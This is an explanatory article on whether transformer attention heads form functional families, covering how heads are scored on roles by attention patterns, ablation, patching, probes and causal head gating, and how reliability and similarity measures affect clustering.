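# Do attention heads form functional families? Clustering heads by their roles, and how the method misleads

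## Attention heads, roles and the claim that heads form families

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other current language model. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Researchers have named many of them for what they appear to do (copying heads, retrieval heads, even reasoning heads), and many researchers also claim that heads form functional families, groups whose members function more like one another than like heads outside the group. The evidence is usually statistical. Researchers score every head on a list of roles, then use a clustering algorithm to group heads with similar scores. A role is a function, such as copying a repeated token, or a task used as a proxy for that function. It is hard to tell whether the resulting groups reflect how the model is organized or just which roles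 the researchers chose.

### What a head reads and writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds an update to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token's vector and everything that earlier components have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, credits *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) with the picture of a shared stream that components read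 from and write to.

Several heads work in parallel in the attention part of a layer. From the stream, each head computes a query vector $q_t$ for the current position $t$, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for the current position and every earlier one. The match between query and key sets how much weight each position gets, and the head writes a weighted sum of the values back into the stream:

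$$a_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{update}_t = W_O \sum_j a_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, $W_O$ is a learned matrix, and the softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. If three positions have scaled matches of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are in the ratio $e^2 : 1 : 1$, so the head puts about 79 per cent of its attention on the first position and splits the rest evenly between the other two.

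Where a head attends therefore does not determine what it writes. *Attention Head Labels*, a set of online notes, describes a well-known case in which the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads attend to "Mary" and raise its probability as the next word, while others can attend to the same name and lower it. Attention weights alone would not distinguish them.

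Because the heads' updates are added together, an experimenter can ablate one head, which means deleting its update while leaving the other heads in the layer unchanged. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a switch, normally 1, and set the switch to 0 for the head under test. Other experimenters substitute the head's average output, which disturbs later layers less. If the model then does worse at a task, it was relying on that head. If it does just as well, the experimenter can conclude only that the head is redundant given all the others. In the "Mary" example, ablating the heads that promote the name does less damage than expected, because backup heads that contributed little before start promoting it.

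Three kinds of head come up often. A previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it and copies information about that token into the current position. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it promotes "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a retrieval head as one that attends most strongly to a token in the relevant passage of a long text when the model copies that token into its answer.

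### Specialisation, grouping and independence

People who say that attention heads form families tend to conflate three claims. The first is that some heads specialise, doing one kind of work far more than other kinds. The second is that heads divide into distinct sets, with few heads in between. The third is that these sets work separately, so that an engineer could remove one without harming the functions of another. Evidence for specialisation is plentiful, and writers often present it as though it also established the other two claims.

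An invented example shows why it does not. Two small models have six heads each, and every head has a score from 0 to 1 on each of two roles, induction and attending to the previous token.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Head 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, previous token | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Model A, induction | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
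| Model B, previous token | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Model B, induction | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Each model's pair of rows is a small role-by-head matrix, and each column is one head's role profile. Both models contain specialised heads, such as heads 1 and 6, which each have the same scores in model A as in model B. In model A, the previous-token score falls by 0.16 from each head to the next, so there is no clear boundary between families. In model B, it falls by 0.72 between heads 3 and 4 and by only 0.02 between other neighbouring heads, so only model B has groups. A clustering algorithm set to find two groups would still return the same two lists of heads for both models.

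The groups in model B are not independent either. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Olsson and colleagues explain that it can do this because a head in an earlier layer has already copied information about the preceding token into each position. Ablating the previous-token heads therefore removes information the induction heads need, even if the two groups separate cleanly in the table. Ablating the induction heads leaves the previous-token heads working as before.

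Neuroscientists have a stricter standard for independence, the double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. Results in full-sized models often fall short of it. Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5 per cent of the total, and every model they tested fell below 50 on a test of finding one planted sentence in a long text. Switching off random other heads had much less effect. The same ablation also impaired step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to keep referring back to the question and to its own earlier steps, but it barely affected questions that the model answered directly from memory. A separately labelled family of reasoning heads would therefore not function without the retrieval heads. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, likewise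 conclude that a head's role depends on its interactions with other heads.

### Where the idea came from

The case for specialisation dates largely from two 2019 papers. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models whose encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 48 heads. Among the heads that mattered most, they found positional heads, which attend to a neighbouring token; syntactic heads, which link grammatically related words such as a verb and its object; and a head that attends to the rarest words in the sentence. They used explicit criteria, counting a head as positional, for instance, if its strongest attention went to one fixed relative position at least 90 per cent of the time. They then attached an adjustable gate to each head, added a penalty for open gates, and continued training. In an English–Russian model, closing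 38 of the 48 gates lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 0.15 from about 30. The gates on the positional and syntactic heads were the last to close.

These results are good evidence that heads specialise, but weak evidence that they form groups. Some heads served more than one grammatical relation, and positional heads also began to track syntax as pruning went on. Because the model kept training during pruning, this change may be an adjustment to the removal of other heads rather than a feature of the original heads. Still, it would be unexpected if a head's family were a fixed property.

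Michel and colleagues removed heads without retraining. In their translation model, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and in half of those cases the translations improved. When they removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, they could take out only about 20 per cent before quality fell noticeably. The figure was about 40 per cent for BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond those points performance dropped sharply. Many heads evidently compensate for one another, so a head can matter even if removing it alone makes no significant difference. Pruning can still test specialisation. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports that, in a simplified mathematical model of attention, pruning can continue until roughly one head remains for each hidden feature in the data.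 But the experimenters set the number of features themselves, and nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model.

Sorting units by their profile over many tasks came from computational neuroscience, where researchers train small recurrent networks as stand-ins for brain circuits. These networks process a signal step by step and feed their own state back into themselves. In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained a single network on 20 related cognitive tasks and found clusters of units, each mainly active in its own subset of the tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) refined the procedure in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They split 15 tasks into periods, such as seeing a stimulus, remembering it and responding. For every unit and period, they measured how much the unit's activity varied between stimuli and divided that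 by the unit's largest value. They then clustered the rows and columns of this table, choosing the grouping with the highest ratio of distances between clusters to distances within them. Finally they switched off whole clusters, which gave them evidence about the clusters' independence that the table could not provide. In networks whose units can only have positive activity, each loss damaged particular components of the tasks rather than performance in general.

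The clusters depended on the network's activation function. Yang and colleagues did not find the same clear clusters in networks built with tanh, which allows negative activity and levels off at both ends. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, re-examined this contrast using two tasks that share no computational requirements. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to judge which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with a positive-only function, 74 per cent of units specialised in one of the tasks, against 30 per cent with tanh. Ablating sets of units in the tanh networks gave a score of 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. When they first rotated the coordinates describing the network's activity and then ablated sets of the new coordinates, the index rose to 0.37, and a more flexible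 linear transformation raised it to 0.47. Two functions can therefore be at least partly separable even when no grouping of the units shows it. Likewise, a failure to find families among attention heads would not prove that the model's functions are entangled.

The method carries over to transformers by replacing units with heads and cognitive tasks with language tasks. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) applies it to heads for eight cognitive functions in language models, and *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) does the same in models that also take images. The recurrent networks learned exactly the tasks that made up their profiles, so the profiles covered everything the networks had been trained to do. But a language model learned to predict text, and a researcher has to select its task battery, the set of tasks and prompts that stand for the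 roles, from an open-ended range. Another researcher could choose a different battery.

### What depends on the answer

Engineers already make design decisions about individual heads. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps standard attention, whose computation grows with the square of the text's length, only for heads that matter for retrieval, and gives the rest a substitute that needs less computation. It identifies the retrieval heads with a few runs over a small calibration set. With seven substitute heads for every standard one, the model matched the long-text performance of a design that mixes whole layers at three to one. The selection clearly works on the reported tests, with further training to help the model adapt. If other heads do the retrieving in kinds of text absent from the calibration set, the model would retrieve less well there, and these tests would not show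 it.

Editing a model's behaviour relies on the same assumption. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) blocks or amplifies a few heads to change whether a model follows the text or the image when it has both. It compares the effect with that of random heads, and checks that blocking preserves general abilities. Barez and colleagues list editing, steering and monitoring among the safety uses of this kind of research, and warn that an intervention that works on one task may fail in another setting. Monitoring is perhaps the most vulnerable to such failures. Wu and colleagues observed that when a model invents an answer instead of finding it in the text, its retrieval heads mostly attend to the first token of the input. A monitor could check for that pattern, but it would protect users only if the heads found with planted sentences are also the ones that retrieve from contracts or medical records.

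There is some direct evidence that a label can overstate what a head does. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines heads that help a model work out the meaning of ambiguous words. In a model with 410 million parameters, these heads behaved fairly consistently when a word's position or part of speech was changed. The heads in a 14-million-parameter model were much less robust to these changes, and may perform some simpler operation that happens to help with ambiguity. If the heads had been tested only on the original sentences, "disambiguation head" would have seemed a fair name in both models.

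Michel and colleagues tested early on whether findings about heads carry over to other data. They ablated the same heads on two datasets from different domains, and the effects correlated at above 0.5. They made this comparison for translation and for sentence inference, but in each case the two datasets shared the same task. Uses such as monitoring also need a family found on some tasks to remain the same family on other kinds of tasks.

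A study of head families usually has five steps, and the choices made at each step can change the families. The researcher first scores every head on every role, by observing where it attends or by ablating it. The researcher then scales the scores, and the scaling method determines whether a head that is strong at everything counts as similar to a weak head with the same relative strengths. The third step is to measure the similarity between each pair of scaled profiles, and the fourth is to group the heads with an algorithm, often with the number of groups fixed in advance. Finally, the researcher checks the groups against artificial data that contain no families, against tasks not used to form the groups, and by ablation.

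## Scoring each head on each role

Each entry in a role-by-head matrix comes from a small experiment. Researchers use several kinds of experiment, which can disagree completely because a head may attend to the right word without affecting the answer, and vice versa. The table lists the main methods and the approximate compute each needs to score one role in a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama 3.1 8B. A forward pass is one run of the model on a batch of prompts, and a backward pass computes how sensitive the result is to each internal value.

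| Method | Question | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Where does the head attend? | 1 forward pass |
| Single-head ablation | How much worse is the model without this head? | 1,025 forward passes |
| Activation patching | How much of the difference between two prompts passes through this head? | 1,026 forward passes |
| Attribution patching | The same, estimated from a gradient | 2 forward passes, 1 backward |
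| Probe | What can a classifier read from the head's output? | 1 forward pass, then 1,024 small classifiers |
| Random joint ablation | What does removing this head add, on average, when others are missing too? | 100 to 200 evaluations |
| Causal head gating | Does the task still need this head when other heads can close? | Three training runs per seed, each with 1,024 adjustable gates |

### Scores from attention patterns

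Attention scores are the cheapest because one pass gives the attention weights of every head. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, defines a selectivity ratio for six patterns, including induction and attention to the previous token:

$$\text{sel}(h) = \frac{\text{attention from the current position to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the context and $k$ is the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, the denominator is 1/255, so a head that puts 20 per cent of its attention on the target scores 51. Xu assigns a head to the pattern on which it scores highest, if that score is above 30. To count as part of a circuit, a head must score at least 50 for induction or 100 for the previous token.

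The threshold of 50 has some causal support. In Pythia 410M, an open model, ablating every head that scored above it reduced accuracy on an induction test to zero. In three larger models, the heads scoring above 50 accounted for 94 to 100 per cent of the ablation effect. These results cover only induction, so they don't support using the same threshold for other roles.

The formula also leaves open how to calculate the denominator. With 256 tokens the ratio cannot exceed 255, yet Xu reports a previous-token head with a ratio of 27,776. The denominator there was evidently the attention the head gave to other positions, which shrinks as the head becomes more focused. Calculated that way, a head with 90 per cent of its attention on the target scores about 2,300 and one with 99 per cent scores about 25,000, so two heads that behave almost identically can end up far apart in the matrix.

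The test text is often artificial. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which each sequence consists of 100 random tokens repeated once, and each head's scores are averaged over 128 such sequences. The same sequences are used to score previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that attend to duplicates. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning to guide a head to the target, so the score isolates literal matching.

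But induction heads do more than literal matching. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic built for inspecting heads over a broad range of text, and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5. Its induction score is a head's average attention from the second occurrence of a token to the token that followed the first. One head does some literal induction, but in a poem it also attends from "gleam" to the line break after an earlier "dream". The score does not count this, because "gleam" has not appeared before. The researchers traced the match to the shared vowel sound. The head then copies the content at the position it attends to, as a literal induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, antonyms, or the first items of two lists.

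A matrix with only the literal score would miss this looser matching. The gap also depends on depth, since Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads tend to copy literally and middle-layer ones match more loosely. A clustering could therefore separate early heads from middle ones and make one operation with two matching rules look like two functions.

The score for retrieval heads has a similar gap, because it counts only heads that attend to a token while the model copies it word for word. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compares this literal score with one based on what each head contributes to the model's output, using NoLiMa, a test whose questions share few words with the passages that answer them. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads by the literal score reduced overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0.292, while ablating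 the top 50 by the contribution score reduced it to zero. Ablating random heads made little difference. The fall to zero might partly reflect general damage to the model's writing, but the literal score clearly missed heads that mattered.

### Removing or replacing one head

For an ablation score, the experimenter runs the prompts for role $r$ with and without head $h$ and averages the loss of confidence in the correct answer:

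$$\Delta_{r,h} = \operatorname{mean}\left[\log p(\text{answer}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid h \text{ ablated})\right]$$

Scoring 1,024 heads on 20 roles takes 20,480 ablated runs. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how easily these runs can go wrong. In the experiment, GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, had to complete a repeated list of four words. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output. By then the matrix $W_O$ has already mixed the heads together, so the slice does not belong to any one head. The correct method zeroes the head's slice before the mixing. Scores from the two methods correlated at 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

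A head's score also depends on how performance is measured. GPT-2 small answered 99.5 per cent of the word lists correctly and none of a set of addition problems. Accuracy on the addition problems could not fall, so every head would have scored zero or below on that role under that measure. Log-probability still changes in both cases.

Even a correct ablation score does not identify the heads that perform the operation. Three of Huang's top five heads for the copying task are in the first layer. An induction head relies on information written by a head in an earlier layer, so these three cannot be induction heads. They may supply something that later heads need, or that the model needs for every task. When Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying, the top five no longer had a statistically significant advantage over random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a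 larger rerun).

A model needs some heads for everything it does. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found one in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing it lowered the model's scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on general benchmarks, and the model often responded to mathematics problems by repeating a single sentence. That head would score high for both mathematics and coding in an ablation matrix, though nothing suggests that it does either.

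Redundancy produces the opposite error. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a code word from earlier in the text and found four heads that attend to it. Removing each head on its own lowered accuracy from 0.843 to 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596. These losses add up to 0.37, but removing all four heads together lowered accuracy by 0.69. The head whose removal had the smallest effect would have an ablation score close to zero, even though it attends to the code word about 40 times as much as to other positions.

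Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output it had on a different prompt. Suppose a prompt contains ten pairs of opposites and then a new word. The experimenter shuffles the answers so that the pairs no longer make sense, and the model fails. Restoring one head's output from the intact prompt shows how much of the correct answer that head can bring back. If $a$ is the head's output on the shuffled prompt, $a+\delta$ its output on the intact one, and $M$ a measure of the model's preference for the correct answer, the score is

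$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a).$$

Anything the two prompts have in common cancels out, so a head that only helps the model function in general should score near zero. But the score depends on how the prompts differ. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing how the prompt is corrupted, or the measure $M$, could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. The score also depends on whether later attention layers can react to the patch. Tan and colleagues froze those layers, so their scores cover only a head's direct effect, not what it contributes through later heads. A previous-token head that helps induction only by passing information to induction heads would therefore score low on induction.

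*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls that would suit most patching studies. One patches the same heads from a prompt with the same rule but different words, which shows whether the heads carry the rule or the words. The other patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit.

### Gradient estimates and probes

Attribution patching avoids separate runs for each head by assuming that the model responds in a straight line. It multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient of $M$:

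$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, while activation patching takes one forward pass per intervention (*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, 2026). The estimate fails where $M$ responds nonlinearly to the patch. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the largest part of the error is usually $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $M$, and that it comes mainly from the layers after the patched head. Their reliability score is the size of this term divided by the size of the estimate, so a high score means an unreliable estimate. If a head's estimate is 0.10 and the correction is −0.08, the score is 0.8 and the corrected effect is 0.02. They suggest estimating every head's effect this way, then correcting the estimates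 with high scores.

Gradient-based estimates can give a head a score near zero when its true effect is large. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change hardly moves the attention, so the gradient is near zero even if a large change would redirect it. In other cases, positive and negative effects cancel in the estimate. A matrix built from gradients should therefore also contain exact patching scores for a sample of heads, including some whose estimated scores are near zero.

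A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as a word's grammatical role, from one head's output. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W z_h + b)$, where $z_h$ is the head's output, and the head's score is the probe's accuracy on examples it was not trained on. *Cognitive Mirrors* fills its matrix this way. Nam and colleagues summarise the standard objections. A simple probe can miss information that is present, a complex one can learn accidental correlations, and high accuracy with either does not show that the model uses the information. For example, a head that only copies a word's identity would score well on any role whose labels depend on which word it is, so it would look versatile even though it does one thing.

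### Estimating all heads from random ablations

Bair and colleagues reduce the number of ablation runs by removing many heads at once. Each run ablates a random subset, and a regression then works out which heads were responsible for the losses. With $m$ runs, the matrix $\Phi$ has a 1 wherever a run ablated a head and a 0 elsewhere, $y$ holds the accuracy of each run, and $\beta_0$ is the baseline. The estimated effects are

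$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2m}\left\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\right\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1 .$$

The final term makes this a Lasso regression, which sets small effects to exactly zero. The method assumes that few heads matter for a task and that their effects roughly add up.

For Llama 3.1 8B, 100 runs were enough to find heads that matter for mathematics. Each run removed about 2 per cent of the heads, so the average head was removed in only two runs. Ablating the five heads with the largest estimated effects lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points on average, and scores on general benchmarks by 1.0. In a direct comparison, ablating the five heads chosen from 100 runs lowered accuracy by 48.4 points, compared with 47.9 for the five chosen from 1,024 single-head ablations. A third method chose five heads one at a time, each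 time removing the head whose loss lowered accuracy most and then retesting the rest. It took 5,120 evaluations, and ablating the heads it found lowered accuracy by 55.4 points.

This method is excellent for finding a few strong heads but poor for filling a matrix. With 100 runs, the Lasso recovered 20 per cent of the top ten heads found by single-head ablation, and with 300 it recovered 27 per cent. Bair and colleagues point out that two heads account for most of the loss on GSM8K, which leaves the rest hard to rank. Clustering needs a profile for every head, and this method would give most heads zeros or noise. It will also miss most redundancy, because when each run removes 2 per cent of heads, a given pair is removed together in only about one run in 2,500.

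### Attention scores against causal scores

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of attention and ablation. It tests four tasks in three open models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which passes each token through a few of its 64 expert sub-networks. For each task, Xu selected heads, usually five, whose attention fitted the role, and replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers, ten times. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation of the random ablations in brackets. In the names task, the model completes sentences like the one about John and Mary.

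| Task and attention pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, attending to the correct name | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| Names, attending to the repeated name | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| Giving a later year, attending to the first year | −69 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −1 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −5 (0.0 ± 0.1) |
| Continuing a sequence, attending to the latest item | −38 (−21.0 ± 29.5) | −81 (−57.5 ± 18.1) | −2 (−21.3 ± 31.7) |

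All three models give the correct year almost every time, but the heads that attend to the first year are vital in Pythia and nearly dispensable in OLMo. The random control changes how to interpret other results. In one OLMo result, removing the five selected heads causes a loss of 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layer causes a loss of 57.5. All five are in the first layer, where removing almost anything does serious damage.

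On the fourth task, the model had to recall which of two people lives in which city. In Pythia, ablating the five heads that best fitted the pattern raised accuracy from 49.0 to 86.4 per cent. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of the text and only secondarily to the city names. An attention-based matrix would have listed these heads as specialists in the task they were hindering, though this is the only clear case of its kind in the study.

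A head's attention score may be right even when removing the head seems to do no harm. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy unchanged but cut the correct name's lead over the other name from 3.95 to 0.95 on the model's internal scale. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the correct name seemed harmless, but removing them together with the heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for removing the repeated-name heads alone. Xu classes the correct-name heads as correlates of the task, but this result suggests that they also serve as a partial backup.

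The study used one trained copy of each model and tested groups of heads instead of single ones, so we can't tell from it how often the two scores would disagree on individual entries, but it does show that neither score can replace the other. If a matrix takes some rows from attention and others from ablation, clustering may group heads by how the researcher measured them. It is safer to build one matrix for each kind of score and see whether the same families appear in both.

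### Causal head gating and repeated fits

A single ablation leaves every other head in place, so redundant heads look useless. Nam and colleagues let all the heads vary together. Their method, causal head gating, multiplies each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the gates by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

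The first term rewards gates that help the model predict the correct text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The second term pushes every gate slightly open if $\lambda$ is positive and slightly closed if it is negative. Here $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the logistic function, with its extremes clipped. Without this push, a gate could stay near 1 either because the task needs the head or because nothing has moved the gate.

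The researchers first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that common starting point they fit them twice more, once with a push to open, giving $G^+$, and once with a push to close, giving $G^-$. A comparison of the two fits gives each head three scores:

- **Facilitating**, $G^-$: the gate stays open despite the push to close it.
- **Interfering**, $1 - G^+$: the gate closes despite the push to open it.
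- **Irrelevant**, $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$: the gate goes whichever way it is pushed.

A head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.10$ scores 0.10 for facilitating, 0.05 for interfering and about 0.86 for irrelevant. Ablation tests supported the labels. Closing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, closing interfering heads made it more probable, and closing irrelevant heads changed little.

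Nam and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds for each of three tasks in four Llama 3 models. Across all tasks, 84.0 per cent of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitating or interfering in at least one fit, but far fewer did so in every fit. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
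| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

On syntax, about 26 per cent of heads scored as facilitating overall, so only about one in twenty of the heads that a typical fit selects would be facilitating in all ten fits. The fits are not arbitrary, though. If each had selected 26 per cent of heads at random, about 95 per cent would have been selected at least once and practically none every time. In mathematics, roughly half the heads that a typical fit selects are facilitating in every fit. The authors attribute the wider use of heads in mathematics to the task's complexity. A task that needs more of the model presumably also leaves fewer heads interchangeable.

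The seed matters so much because some heads are interchangeable. When either of two heads can do a job and the fitting objective favors closed gates, the fit keeps one head and shuts off the other, and small differences between runs decide which. In a profile taken from one fit, one head then scores near 1 on that role and the other near 0, so a clustering tends to separate them even though both can do the same job.

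Averaging over seeds would give both heads a score of about 0.5, which makes them similar again but also makes them look only moderately important. Taking the maximum gives both a score near 1. Nam and colleagues used the maximum when they compared their scores with patching, and the heads that patching had identified scored significantly higher than the rest. On syntax, however, the maximum would mark about 70 per cent of heads as facilitating, too many to distinguish them well. Keeping both the mean and the spread for each entry is better because it distinguishes a head that is always half open from one that is fully open in half the fits.

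By low modularity, Nam and colleagues mean that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, and that a model contains several different sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Role profiles can still form distinct groups rather than a continuous spread. For example, a model could have two sharply distinct families whose members constantly substitute for one another, and causal head gating would still find low modularity.

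### Reliability before clustering

The choice of prompts adds noise to the scores, as the seed does. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that importance scores vary from input to input even when researchers measure them by exact intervention. The standard check is split-half reliability, which involves dividing the prompts into two halves, scoring every head on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores across heads. For ablation, this check needs no extra runs because the experimenter can save the result for each prompt and average the halves separately.

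The results vary widely. Huang's ablation scores had a rank correlation of 0.974 between halves. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, removed one direction from each head's output, a smaller change than ablating the whole head, and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The correlation between halves was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Pythia 410M and 0.42 in Pythia 160M. For a geometric measure of the same heads' outputs, which involved no intervention, the correlation was above 0.99 in all three models. Basavaraj and Kumar call an effect reliable at 0.6 or above and unresolvable below 0.3.

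Low reliability also lowers the measured correlation between roles. If two sets of scores have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$ and independent errors, a perfect underlying correlation will appear as only about $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. Two roles with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 would correlate at about 0.45 even if they depended on exactly the same heads, and a researcher could easily mistake that for evidence of two partly separate functions.

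A score can be highly reliable, however, without measuring the intended role. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) examined a method for locating heads responsible for social bias. Its scores had split-half reliabilities of about 0.95 in two models. When Alam asked the same questions with four different instructions, the choice of instruction explained 64 per cent of the variation in the selected heads' score, and whether the answer was biased explained 27 per cent. Both halves of a prompt set can share a feature unrelated to the role, which makes the score consistently wrong. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that rephrasing the prompts for a task changes which components appear to matter. Huang's 0.974 came from two halves that used the same template, so it is weak evidence about other wordings.

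A role's correlation can also be high because a few heads have very large scores, even when the order of the other thousand is noise. A rank correlation reduces this problem. Since clustering compares heads, it also helps to correlate each head's profile from one half with its profile from the other.

Researchers should therefore estimate every entry on two halves of the prompts, preferably with different wordings, repeat any fitted or randomly sampled score with several seeds, and report the correlations for every role before clustering. A role whose correlations are too low needs more prompts or should be left out of the matrix.

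## Scaling the profiles and measuring how alike two heads are

A clustering algorithm groups heads using a measure of how alike each pair is, and common measures can give opposite answers for the same pair. Let $x_r$ and $y_r$ be two heads' scores on role $r$. The Euclidean distance and the cosine are

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_r (x_r-y_r)^2}, \qquad \cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_r x_r y_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r x_r^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r y_r^2}}.$$

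The Pearson correlation between two heads is the cosine similarity of their profiles after subtracting each profile's mean. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it uses only the order of the scores. The table compares four invented heads with head A, whose scores on three roles are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26.

| Head | Distance from A | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
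| B (0.26, 0.28, 0.30) | 0.06 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |
| C (0.03, 0.028, 0.026) | 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D (0.80, 0.78, 0.76) | 0.87 | 0.999 | 1 | 1 |
| E (0.90, 0.28, 0.26) | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1 |

Euclidean distance counts every difference, so B is A's nearest neighbour. Cosine ignores overall size, so C, which has a tenth of A's effect on every role, counts as identical to A. Pearson also ignores any amount added equally to all roles, as in D. Spearman ignores even a tripled score, as in E, because the order of the scores stays the same.

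Heads A and B have a cosine of 0.99 because each matters about equally for all three roles, and a Pearson correlation of −1 because their slight differences between roles run in opposite directions. An engineer deciding which heads to prune would want to treat them as alike, while a researcher looking for specialists might want to separate them. But a Pearson correlation over only three roles is weak evidence. If the scores were pure noise from a normal distribution, 29 per cent of pairs would have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9. With eight roles, about 0.2 per cent would.

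### General importance

Cosine gives a high value for A and B because of what the two profiles share. If two heads have the same mean score $g$, the same standard deviation $s$ across roles and a Pearson correlation of $r$, then

$$\cos = \frac{g^2 + r s^2}{g^2 + s^2}.$$

A head's mean score over the roles measures its general importance. When that mean is large relative to the standard deviation, all heads look alike under cosine. If the mean is three times the standard deviation, the cosine between two heads cannot fall below 0.8, even if their preferences are exactly opposite. For A and B, the mean is 17 times the standard deviation.

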